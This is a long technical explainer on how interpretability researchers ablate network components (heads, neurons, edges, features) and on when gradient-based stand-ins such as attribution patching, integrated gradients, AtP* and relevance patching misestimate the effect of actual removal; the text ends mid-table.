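# When continuous relaxations misrepresent the effect of discretely removing network components

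## What does it mean to remove a component, and how is removal made continuous?

Neural networks learn their behaviour through training, so nobody designs the individual parts or knows in advance what each one does. One way to find out is to switch a part off and see what the network can no longer do. Researchers call this ablation, a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Engineers also delete parts to make networks smaller (pruning), and some safety researchers hope to delete the parts behind a dangerous capability.

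A component is either in the network or removed from it. Large networks have too many components to test every removal, let alone every combination of removals, so researchers often use a continuous relaxation. They let each component be present to any degree between zero and one, then use gradients to estimate the effects of removal, because a gradient takes little computation and covers all the components at once. These estimates may not match what happens when a component is actually removed.

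### The parts

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

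Attention layers consist of heads, which move information between token positions. A head computes a query vector at the position that receives information, and a key vector and a value vector at each position that might supply it. The softmax function converts the match between the query and each key into weights that add up to one. These weights set how much of each position's value the head takes. Heads in the same layer run independently and add their outputs to the stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate with the attention layers and work on each position separately. Each MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

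Because each part's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can also intervene on an edge, the connection from one part to one later part, without changing what other parts receive from the same output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads that much of this literature uses. Researchers can also remove learned features. Single neurons often match no human concept, so researchers train tools such as sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation vector as a combination of many learned directions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats a feature as one coordinate of an activation after a change of coordinates, so removing the feature means altering that coordinate and converting back to the original coordinates. Below, "component" can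 mean a head, neuron, edge or feature.

### What takes the component's place

Because later layers still need an input, ablating a component always means replacing its output with some other value, and the result depends on that value.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes zero a component's neutral value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation also removes. They instead use mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over some set of inputs. This removes the information that varies across those inputs and keeps what they share. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave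 a drink to" with "Mary". They averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so that the substitute still carried the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a different input. When that input is a matched counterpart of the original, the method is usually called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one and measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Components that deal with English, or with the fact that a place name should follow, do the same thing in both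 runs, so patching them doesn't change the logits.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance. Replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but it can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. Later layers then treat the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in training. To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that keeps the ablated model's output closest to the original, found by gradient descent. Because the constant doesn't depend on the particular input, this still removes all the information the activation carried about it, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

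For the median attention head or MLP block on the IOI task, replacing the component with Li and Janson's optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. The method is designed to minimize damage, though, because it measures how well the model could do without the component if given a constant fitted to the task.

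The choice of ablation method changes which components count as important, as well as the size of their measured effects. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". The only useful information that one of its edges carries is the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves this information and the edge looks irrelevant. Zero ablation removes the information, and the edge looks essential. Each result is correct for a different definition of the task.

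Trained models show the same sensitivity to the substitute value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one alone, and checked how well the ranking picked out known backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 when the removed head's output was replaced with zero, 0.691 with a resampled value and 0.753 with the mean. Repeating the experiment with another substitute is a sensible precaution, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this by rerunning its zero-ablation experiments with means. A much harder test would require the model to keep working when an irrelevant component is set to any value it took during pretraining. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even its unusually clean circuits did far worse on that test than under mean ablation.

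### Removal as the corner of a cube

One function is enough to compare removal with its continuous stand-ins. Choose n components and a replacement value for each, and give component i a number mᵢ. Later layers then receive

mᵢ × (the component's own activation) + (1 − mᵢ) × (its replacement value).

F(m) is the resulting metric, for example the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The network is intact when every mᵢ is 1, and setting mᵢ to 0 removes component i. A component's "own activation" is what it computes in the current run, which can change when something upstream is removed.

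If each mᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the possible settings fill an n-dimensional cube, and its 2ⁿ corners are the actual removals. Hanna and colleagues represent removals with a binary number for each edge in the network, while Li and Janson also allow the values in between. The network can still be run at points inside the cube, but no component is fully removed there.

Take a single component with F(m) = sigmoid(8m − 4), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The intact network scores F(1) = 0.982 and the network without the component scores F(0) = 0.018, so removal lowers the metric by 0.96. A researcher who used slopes instead would get very different answers depending on where the slope came from:

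| Quantity | Drop in the metric |
|---|---|
| Actual removal, F(1) − F(0) | 0.96 |
| Slope at m = 1 | 0.14 |
| Slope at m = 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Average slope at m = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 0.96 |

The slope at m = 1 is the estimate that attribution patching gives. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the network as locally linear: multiply the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. In the notation above, the predicted drop is

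∂F/∂mᵢ = (own activation − replacement value) · (gradient of the metric),

with the slope taken at the corner where every component is present. (Nanda originally patched clean activations into a corrupted run, which amounts to taking the slope at the opposite corner.) In the example the curve has almost flattened out at m = 1, so the estimate misses about 85% of the effect. Now suppose a second component lowers the metric in a straight line, by 0.2 in total. Its slope is 0.2 everywhere, and attribution patching ranks it above the first component although removing it does about a fifth of the damage. The first component is then a false negative. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces such as head outputs and bad for the whole residual stream; how often it fails in practice is a matter for measurement.

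The midpoint errs in the other direction. Its slope of 2 predicts a drop twice as large as the whole range of the metric.

Integrated gradients avoid choosing a point by averaging the slope along the whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to score the inputs of a network, such as pixels, and motivated it with an even starker case. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, yet its gradient at x = 2 is exactly zero. For a single component that moves alone, the average is exact, by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

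∫₀¹ F′(m) dm = F(1) − F(0).

The only remaining error comes from using a finite number of points. For the sigmoid, five points give 0.957, close to the true value of 0.964.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that when several components move together, their scores add up to the difference in the function's value between the two ends of the path. But a component's score can differ from the effect of removing it alone. One of their examples is the function min(x₁, x₂), with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path, it receives the whole score of 1 and x₂ receives nothing. Yet setting x₂ alone to zero takes the function from 1 to 0.

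Practical versions of continuous removal move components together. Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of two inputs in five steps and collect gradients for every edge at each step, so each edge's score comes from runs in which everything else has shifted too. The exact version would need a separate path for each component and would take more computation than removing them one by one.

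Learned masks range more freely over the inside of the cube. The researcher treats the mᵢ as parameters and trains them to keep the model's output close to the original while pushing as many of them as possible towards zero. Training usually ends at a point inside the cube, which the researcher then rounds to a corner, where the network may behave differently. Steering amplifies a feature or adds a direction to the activations, which often means leaving the cube. In the sigmoid example, doubling the component (m = 2) raises the metric by less than 0.02, which doesn't indicate that removing it (m = 0) would lower the metric by 0.96.

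### Why anyone uses the stand-ins

Each exact removal takes a forward pass, one full run of the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. The figure is easy to check. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives Chinchilla 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 dimensions, with four times as many neurons in each layer, and a neuron at each token position counts as its own node:

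80 × 32,768 × 1,024 ≈ 2.7 billion.

Patching every node once means running 2.7 billion prompts of 1,024 tokens each, or roughly 2.75 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Training takes about three times as much compute per token as patching, because each backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much as a forward pass. An exhaustive sweep would therefore use close to two thirds of Chinchilla's training compute, and would yield the single-neuron effects for one pair of prompts. Shortcuts exist, such as patching a whole layer first and patching its parts separately only if the layer matters, but they assume that unimportant groups don't contain important parts.

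Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. Nanda estimated that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for the heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt. Integrated gradients multiply this small amount of computation by the number of steps, which many researchers accept. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which studies why language models overstate their confidence in their answers, uses them because exact patching is faithful but computationally intensive, and plain gradients become unreliable where the network saturates. Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching only on the two smallest of their four models.

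The edges of GPT-2 small alone can be removed in 2^32,491 different combinations, a number with 9,781 digits. No increase in computing power will make it feasible to test them all, so methods that deal with joint removal have to sample or search. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), for example, trains on a mixture of random masks and masks optimised to do the most harm.

The best defence of fast gradient estimates is that they don't have to be trusted on their own. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank all nodes by the estimate, then actually patch those at the top of the list. If the gradient overrates a component, patching it exposes the error with one forward pass. False negatives matter more for this use, because a component ranked too low is never patched.

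### One component, a set, and what suffices alone

Asking whether components matter can mean asking what happens when we remove one component (a single mᵢ is 0), what happens when we remove a set of them (every mᵢ in the set is 0), or whether a set is enough by itself (every mᵢ outside the set is 0). Each question corresponds to different corners of the cube.

The last of these is the usual test of a circuit, a subset of components that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is gone. Mueller and colleagues define it as

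(F(circuit only) − F(nothing)) / (F(everything) − F(nothing)),

where "nothing" means the network with all components ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a converse test, completeness: removing the circuit itself should do about as much damage as removing everything.

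Wang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small answer all three questions, and the answers conflict. Removing any one MLP layer after the first left the model able to do the IOI task, but removing all of them at once made it unable to. The Name Movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, seemed central to the mechanism, but knocking them all out lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over. The circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when the rest of the heads were ablated. That percentage depends on the method. Miller and colleagues reran the test on edges instead of whole heads, still at the token positions that the circuit specifies, and got a median well above 100%.

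Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements with logic gates. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both components A and B, so removing either one breaks it and neither is enough alone. In an OR gate, either component is enough alone, so the behaviour breaks only when both are removed. Removing components one at a time therefore identifies both in the AND case and neither in the OR case. In the OR case, a sufficiency test accepts A as a complete circuit and misses B.

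An accurate estimate of the wrong quantity can therefore produce a poor circuit. Mueller and colleagues built circuits for the IOI task in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and measured how far their behaviour was from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes (0 is best, and random circuits scored 0.72). Circuits built from exact single-edge effects scored 0.49, while circuits built from integrated gradients, which only approximate those effects, scored 0.02. The exact method ran on fewer examples because it needs more compute, which may account for part of the gap. But Mueller and colleagues also point to a more fundamental limitation: exact patching, like its approximations, scores each edge as if all the others were still in place.

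## How well do gradients predict the removal of one component?

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a removal from the gradient of the metric at the intact network. The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly as the component moves to its replacement value, so its accuracy depends on how close to linear that change is. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared these estimates with actual patching on 100 prompts of the IOI task, in which a model has to choose the correct one of two names. The two measures correlated at 0.98 for the attention layers of GPT-2 small, but at 0.006 for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, which has the same design and about six times as many parameters.

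No single figure for the method's accuracy can cover both results. The estimate fails for several unrelated reasons, and they need different repairs.

### A metric with no slope

The simplest failure comes from the choice of metric. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) is an algorithm that patches a network's edges one at a time and deletes those that make little difference. Its designers recommended judging each deletion by the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predicted probability distribution is from the intact model's. The KL divergence is zero when the two agree and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum for the intact network, and its gradient there is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero, however much damage its removal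 would do.

They avoid the problem by using a metric made for the task, such as the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, which has a nonzero gradient at the intact network. Averaging gradients along the path also helps, since the gradient of the KL divergence is zero only at its minimum. But a logit difference depends on only two tokens, so a removal can ruin the model's other predictions without changing the difference. Kramár and colleagues mostly use the log probability of the correct token, and note that a logit difference may make attribution patching look more accurate than it is because it is linear in the final logits.

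### Saturated attention

Attention heads are a more troublesome case. When only one key changes, the softmax weight on its position is a sigmoid of the match score between that key and the query, so it flattens out near 0 and 1. If a head puts a weight of 0.99 on a position and the replacement key lowers the match score by 8, the weight falls to 0.03. The slope of the sigmoid at 0.99 is 0.99 × 0.01, so a linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.08, about a twelfth of the real one. The estimate therefore makes the keys and queries of a head that attends firmly to one position look irrelevant, even though this firm attention is often what makes the head important.

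Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the corrected estimate is

(attention weights with the replacement query − original attention weights) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights).

Combining the queries saved from the run on the reference input with the keys from the original run gives the new weights. Changing one key alters only one match score for each query. The weight on that position follows from the sigmoid, and the weights on the other positions grow or shrink in proportion so that all the weights still sum to one. Handling all T keys this way takes on the order of T² operations, compared with T³ for recomputing all the attention weights separately for each key. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

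The test of the correction used Pythia-12B, the largest of a family of open research models. The prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and the reference prompt was about Beijing. Many of the false negatives were keys and queries whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights, as expected from saturation. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement in that experiment.

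The same idea applies wherever a component feeds directly into a curved function. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues patch the value after the activation function instead of before it. An actual patch has the same result either way, but patching after the function removes one source of curvature from the estimate.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component affects the logits directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If these two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, they nearly cancel, and a small error in either one can be a large error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but puts the indirect effect at −0.99, a 10% error, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the component's true importance.

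GradDrop, also from Kramár and colleagues, disrupts such cancellations. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the network, each time setting to zero the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output fixed, so effects that run through the layer disappear from the estimate. For a network with L layers the final score is

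(1 / (L − 1)) × the sum over all layers of |estimate with that layer dropped|.

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the network in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. Its match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component's score has risen tenfold, so the component is much more likely to be shortlisted.

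For the three largest false negatives among neurons that GradDrop corrected, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The first two fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, effects along different indirect paths must have cancelled each other.

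GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer (about half that with some reuse of intermediate results), and the extra compute isn't always worthwhile. Averaging over many prompts already removes much of the problem, because whether two effects cancel depends on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both repairs AtP*, and recommend it for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less sure that gradients suit whole layers, where ordinary patching is often feasible anyway. AtP* also did notably worse when they patched in the other direction, putting clean activations into a corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

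### Curvature in the rest of the network

Saturation and cancellation are special cases. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a general expression for the error. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the replacement value minus a. Moving from a to a + δ in a straight line gives a function of one variable, g(t) = M(a + tδ), with t running from 0 to 1. Its total change is

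g(1) − g(0) = g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) g″(t) dt.

The left side is the effect of actually patching the component. The term g′(0) is the gradient times δ, which is the attribution-patching score, so the integral is the entire error. Its integrand contains the second derivative g″(t) = δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, at that point on the path. If the curvature keeps its initial value all the way, the integral comes to half of it. In general,

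error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian at the starting point and the remainder comes from changes in the curvature along the path. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³ / 6. It therefore shrinks quickly for small changes in activation and can dominate for large ones.

H covers everything between the component and the output. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function is known in closed form, but it is a poor substitute for H. In three models, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected.

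Zhang and Wang conclude that local repairs such as AtP* are bound to be incomplete. That is true of neurons and head outputs, which they tested, but it doesn't count against recomputing the softmax for keys and queries, where the softmax's curvature demonstrably causes large errors. They left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works on different units.

Computing the full Hessian would take far too much memory, but the correction needs only its product with δ. Differentiating the number (gradient · δ) once more gives Hδ directly, at the price of a second backward pass. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the attribution-patching score gives the corrected estimate, and dividing the correction by the score gives a warning sign, the reliability score:

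R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |gradient · δ|).

The leading error is small relative to the estimate when R is far below 1, but when R is close to 1, curvature can change the estimate's size or even its sign. For a metric such as the KL divergence, the denominator of R is zero, so Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite.

When δ is large, one correction may not be enough, so they also split the path into K equal steps and apply the correction at each. The bound on the remainder then falls with K². They tested both versions in five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure takes the five components with the largest true effects and expresses the average error on them as a percentage of the range of true effects:

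| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names (IOI) | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names (IOI) | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names (IOI) | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction removes nearly all of the error in two cases. In another, it makes the error much worse before making it slightly better. It barely changes the error on factual recall.

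A sigmoid can reproduce both the success and the overshoot. For the curve from the previous section, sigmoid(8m − 4), the slope at the intact network predicts that removal lowers the metric by 0.14. One correction step raises the prediction to 0.69, much closer to the true drop of 0.96. Shifting the curve to sigmoid(8m − 6) puts the intact network where the curve bends most sharply. The true drop is then 0.88, and the slope alone happens to predict 0.84. One correction step extrapolates the sharp bend all the way to removal and predicts 3.40, while five steps predict 0.91. Zhang and Wang explain the Pythia-410M result in the same way, saying that the change in activation is too large for a single expansion around the starting point.

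The error on factual recall is harder to explain. When only one component changes, integrated gradients should become exact as the number of points grows. But on factual recall in Pythia-410M, their error was 63.9% with 10 points for each head, almost the same as the 64.4% of the five-step correction. More points may not help, since on the name task in the same model the error was 17.3% with 10 points and about 18.5% with 35. Convergence to the wrong value suggests that integrated gradients and the patch measure slightly different changes, for instance because they were set up differently. Part of the error on factual recall may therefore have a cause other than curvature.

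Such errors can push an important component far down a ranking. In GPT-2, the attention head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Zhang and Wang compare the top 20 heads by each method, and L4H11 is the only head in the true top 20 that the gradient's top 20 leaves out. Its reliability score is 1.32, far above the 0.3 at which they advise suspicion, and one correction step moves the head up to 12th place.

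The reliability score catches most large errors but also flags many components without them. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, for which relative error is hard to predict.

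A more serious objection is that correcting a component's estimate takes more compute than patching the component exactly. The correction needs a separate second backward pass for each component, while exact patching needs only one forward pass. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components keeps 97% of the gain with 28% of the compute, but the reliability score already includes the one-step correction, so flagging can save compute only if the correction that follows uses several steps. They also compared their estimates with the exact effects of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, so patching all of those heads was evidently feasible. The analysis is more useful for explaining the error than for avoiding patching.

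### A different backward pass

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues propose relevance patching, which, like attribution patching, needs little compute. Both methods multiply the change in a component's activation by a coefficient from a single backward pass. In attribution patching, that coefficient is the gradient. Relevance patching replaces it with one computed using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs.

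For activation functions, relevance patching replaces the slope with the ratio of the neuron's output to its input. GPT-2 uses the GELU function, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The function dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, near x = −0.75, so a gradient passing through a neuron there vanishes. Relevance patching treats Φ(x) as a constant and passes back its value, 0.23, instead. This value is the function's average slope between 0 and x, whereas the gradient uses only the slope at x.

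A similar rule covers layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before passing it to each layer. The backward pass treats the divisor as a constant. In models that multiply two signals, another rule halves the gradient passed back to each signal so that the product isn't counted twice.

On the name task the change made an enormous difference for MLP layers. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956, and in GPT-2 small from 0.195 to 0.992. The residual stream also improved in every model, for example from 0.753 to 0.968 in GPT-2 small. Attention outputs gained less, since the gradient was often good there already, and in GPT-2 small the correlation slipped from 0.979 to 0.962. The largest model tested, Qwen2-7B, is less encouraging:

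| Part of Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Relevance patching is clearly better in all three rows, but a correlation of 0.6 leaves most of the variation in the true effects unexplained. Correlation also ignores scale, so even a high one doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size. All these figures come from one task.

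The rules have no guarantee comparable to the one Taylor's theorem gives the Hessian correction. Kramár and colleagues analysed the constant divisor in a toy model that only normalises a vector. Holding the divisor fixed helped when the replacement pointed more than 60 degrees away from the original, and often hurt when the two directions were close. That fits the large gains on the residual stream, where a patch replaces the entire signal. They expect the plain gradient to do better for a single head or neuron, which contributes only a small part of the stream.

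Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to select circuits of learned features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps, while relevance patching needed one.

### How poor estimates can find good circuits

Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate to edges instead of whole components. Syed and colleagues score every edge and keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. They tested it on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and counted how many of the known edges it recovered and how many others it included. It beat ACDC on two of the three, although ACDC patches the edges and edge attribution patching only estimates the effect of patching them.

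Syed and colleagues then compared the estimated and true effects of edges in a small model with four attention layers, which fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. But noise in the estimates is enough to produce such a slope, without any general tendency to exaggerate. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and when two sets of scores have equal spread, the slope of the best-fitting line equals their correlation. The evidence of exaggeration is better for a few outlying edges. When they moved these edges in small steps from the original to the replacement value, the metric levelled off, so the gradient at the original value overstated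 the total change.

Estimates can fit the true effects poorly and still recover a good circuit. R² measures errors in size, and a few large effects dominate it. If an edge has a true effect of 2 and an estimate of 4, the error lowers R² a lot, but the edge is still correctly included in the circuit. Recovering a circuit requires only that most of its edges score above the cutoff and most others below. The scores on the name task met this requirement, with only six edges outside the known circuit scoring beyond ±0.25.

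The known circuits are also a lenient standard in one respect, since the researchers who identified them may have missed edges or included superfluous ones, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement with these circuits is evidence that the gradient finds what careful researchers found by patching, but it isn't direct evidence of what removing a given edge would do. The R² of 0.27 is the relevant measure of how well the gradient predicts that effect, and it is poor.

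### One method, two robot models

All the evidence so far comes from language models, mostly on a few standard tasks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applied attribution patching to two models that control robots, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Both take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The experimenters altered the instructions in 10,000 recorded steps of ten household tasks by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that weren't there, or deleting the instruction. They then measured how much each layer of the part that generates the movements contributed to the resulting change in the model's prediction error.

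The estimated and true effects correlated at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but at 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated and true rankings of the layers correlated at 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 in π0.5.

Instructions with reversed directions caused the worst errors in π0.5. For these, the gradient predicted near-zero effects (0.0002 to 0.0013) in layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, while actual patching gave strongly negative ones. Leaving these instructions out raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation, so they can't fully explain the errors. For the other instruction changes, the gradient mostly underestimated the effects.

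Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that some threshold or saturation takes effect when a direction changes. They patched the output of a whole attention layer, not a single head, and they put clean activations into a corrupted run, the direction in which AtP* did worse. Both choices gave reason to expect poor estimates, but the same choices produced excellent estimates in GR00T N1.7. The two models differ in many ways, including how the instruction reaches the layers that generate movement, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. Good agreement in one model is therefore no reason to trust the gradient in another, even with the same data and the same type of intervention.

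### Learning the error from exact measurements

If theory can't predict the errors, one can measure a few of them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from the observation that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign, and that the error for a given component tends to have the same sign across prompts. In an illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

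Guided-AP uses this pattern to correct the estimates for a single prompt. It patches a small sample of components, spread evenly over the range of estimated effects, and takes the median difference between the true and estimated effects. It adds this median to the estimates for all the unpatched components, then uses the remaining computing time to patch those with the largest estimates. With 256 of the 14,336 neurons patched in each layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely into patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

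The sample has to be representative. Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid the extra computation of sampling by taking the median error from the neurons they were already patching, which had the largest estimates. This made the result worse in eight of nine settings. Errors on components that look important are evidently poor predictors of errors on the rest.

When there are many prompts of the same kind, Guided-AP learns a correction for each component from calibration prompts and applies it to that component's average effect. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% and 79% in two Qwen models, without any patching on the new prompts. On the name task in one of these models, the same procedure raised the error by 52%, probably because it had measured each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts weren't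 typical.

The gains are in average error and may not help a researcher find the important components. On single prompts, Guided-AP and plain patching of the largest estimates both found the ten most important neurons almost perfectly. The shared correction also moves every unpatched estimate by the same amount, so it cannot identify a component that the gradient missed.

### Screening by gradient, verifying by patching

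In practice, most of these weaknesses matter less than they might, because researchers can follow the estimate with a more direct test. Kramár and colleagues use it only as a filter before actual patching. Syed and colleagues similarly use edge attribution patching to discard the least promising edges, then run ACDC on the rest. This recovered the known circuit better than the gradient alone.

Patching only the top-ranked components exposes false positives but misses false negatives below the cutoff. Patching the top 30 heads would reveal L4H11, but patching the top 20 would not. For π0.5, where the ranking was close to random, verifying the top-ranked layers would be little better than verifying randomly chosen ones.

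To find out whether anything important remains below the cutoff, Kramár and colleagues developed a statistical test. It works on groups, so it doesn't need a forward pass for each component:

1. Draw a random subset of components, each with a small probability p such as 1% or 3%, patch all of them in the same run and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
2. For each component outside the verified top of the ranking, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. If effects simply add up, the difference estimates what the component does alone.
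3. Choose a size θ and test, for each of these components, whether the data rule out a true effect of θ or more. Keep the result for the component that is hardest to rule out.
4. Find the smallest θ that the data still rule out for all of them at the chosen confidence level.

The test produces a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component below the cutoff has an effect larger than θ". Kramár and colleagues ran it on Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP* scores. In a case with one large false negative, the bound approached that component's true effect size reasonably early. In a case without any, the bound kept falling as they added samples. For an average over many prompts, each random subset can use a different prompt, which takes much less computation than verifying the top 1,024 components on every prompt.

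The test assumes that the effects of patching separate components add up, instead of relying on gradients. If patching two components together does more or less than the sum of their separate effects, the estimate for each one shifts by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. A smaller p reduces this shift, but the shift can still be large if a component interacts with thousands of others. A smaller p also means that each component appears in fewer subsets, so the test needs more runs.

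Even with perfect data, the bound applies only to the effect of removing a component alone. If two heads form an OR gate, removing either one alone has no effect. The test would correctly find no false negative, although removing both would destroy the behaviour.

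## Why do single scores fail when several components are removed together?

Let mᵢ again be 1 when component i is present and 0 when it is gone. An OR gate, or redundant pair, then has the metric

F = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

An AND gate, or joint pair, has F = m₁m₂. For comparison, the table also includes a pair whose contributions add up, F = (m₁ + m₂) / 2.

| | Redundant pair | Joint pair | Additive pair |
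|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for one component at the intact network | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of removing one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each component | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
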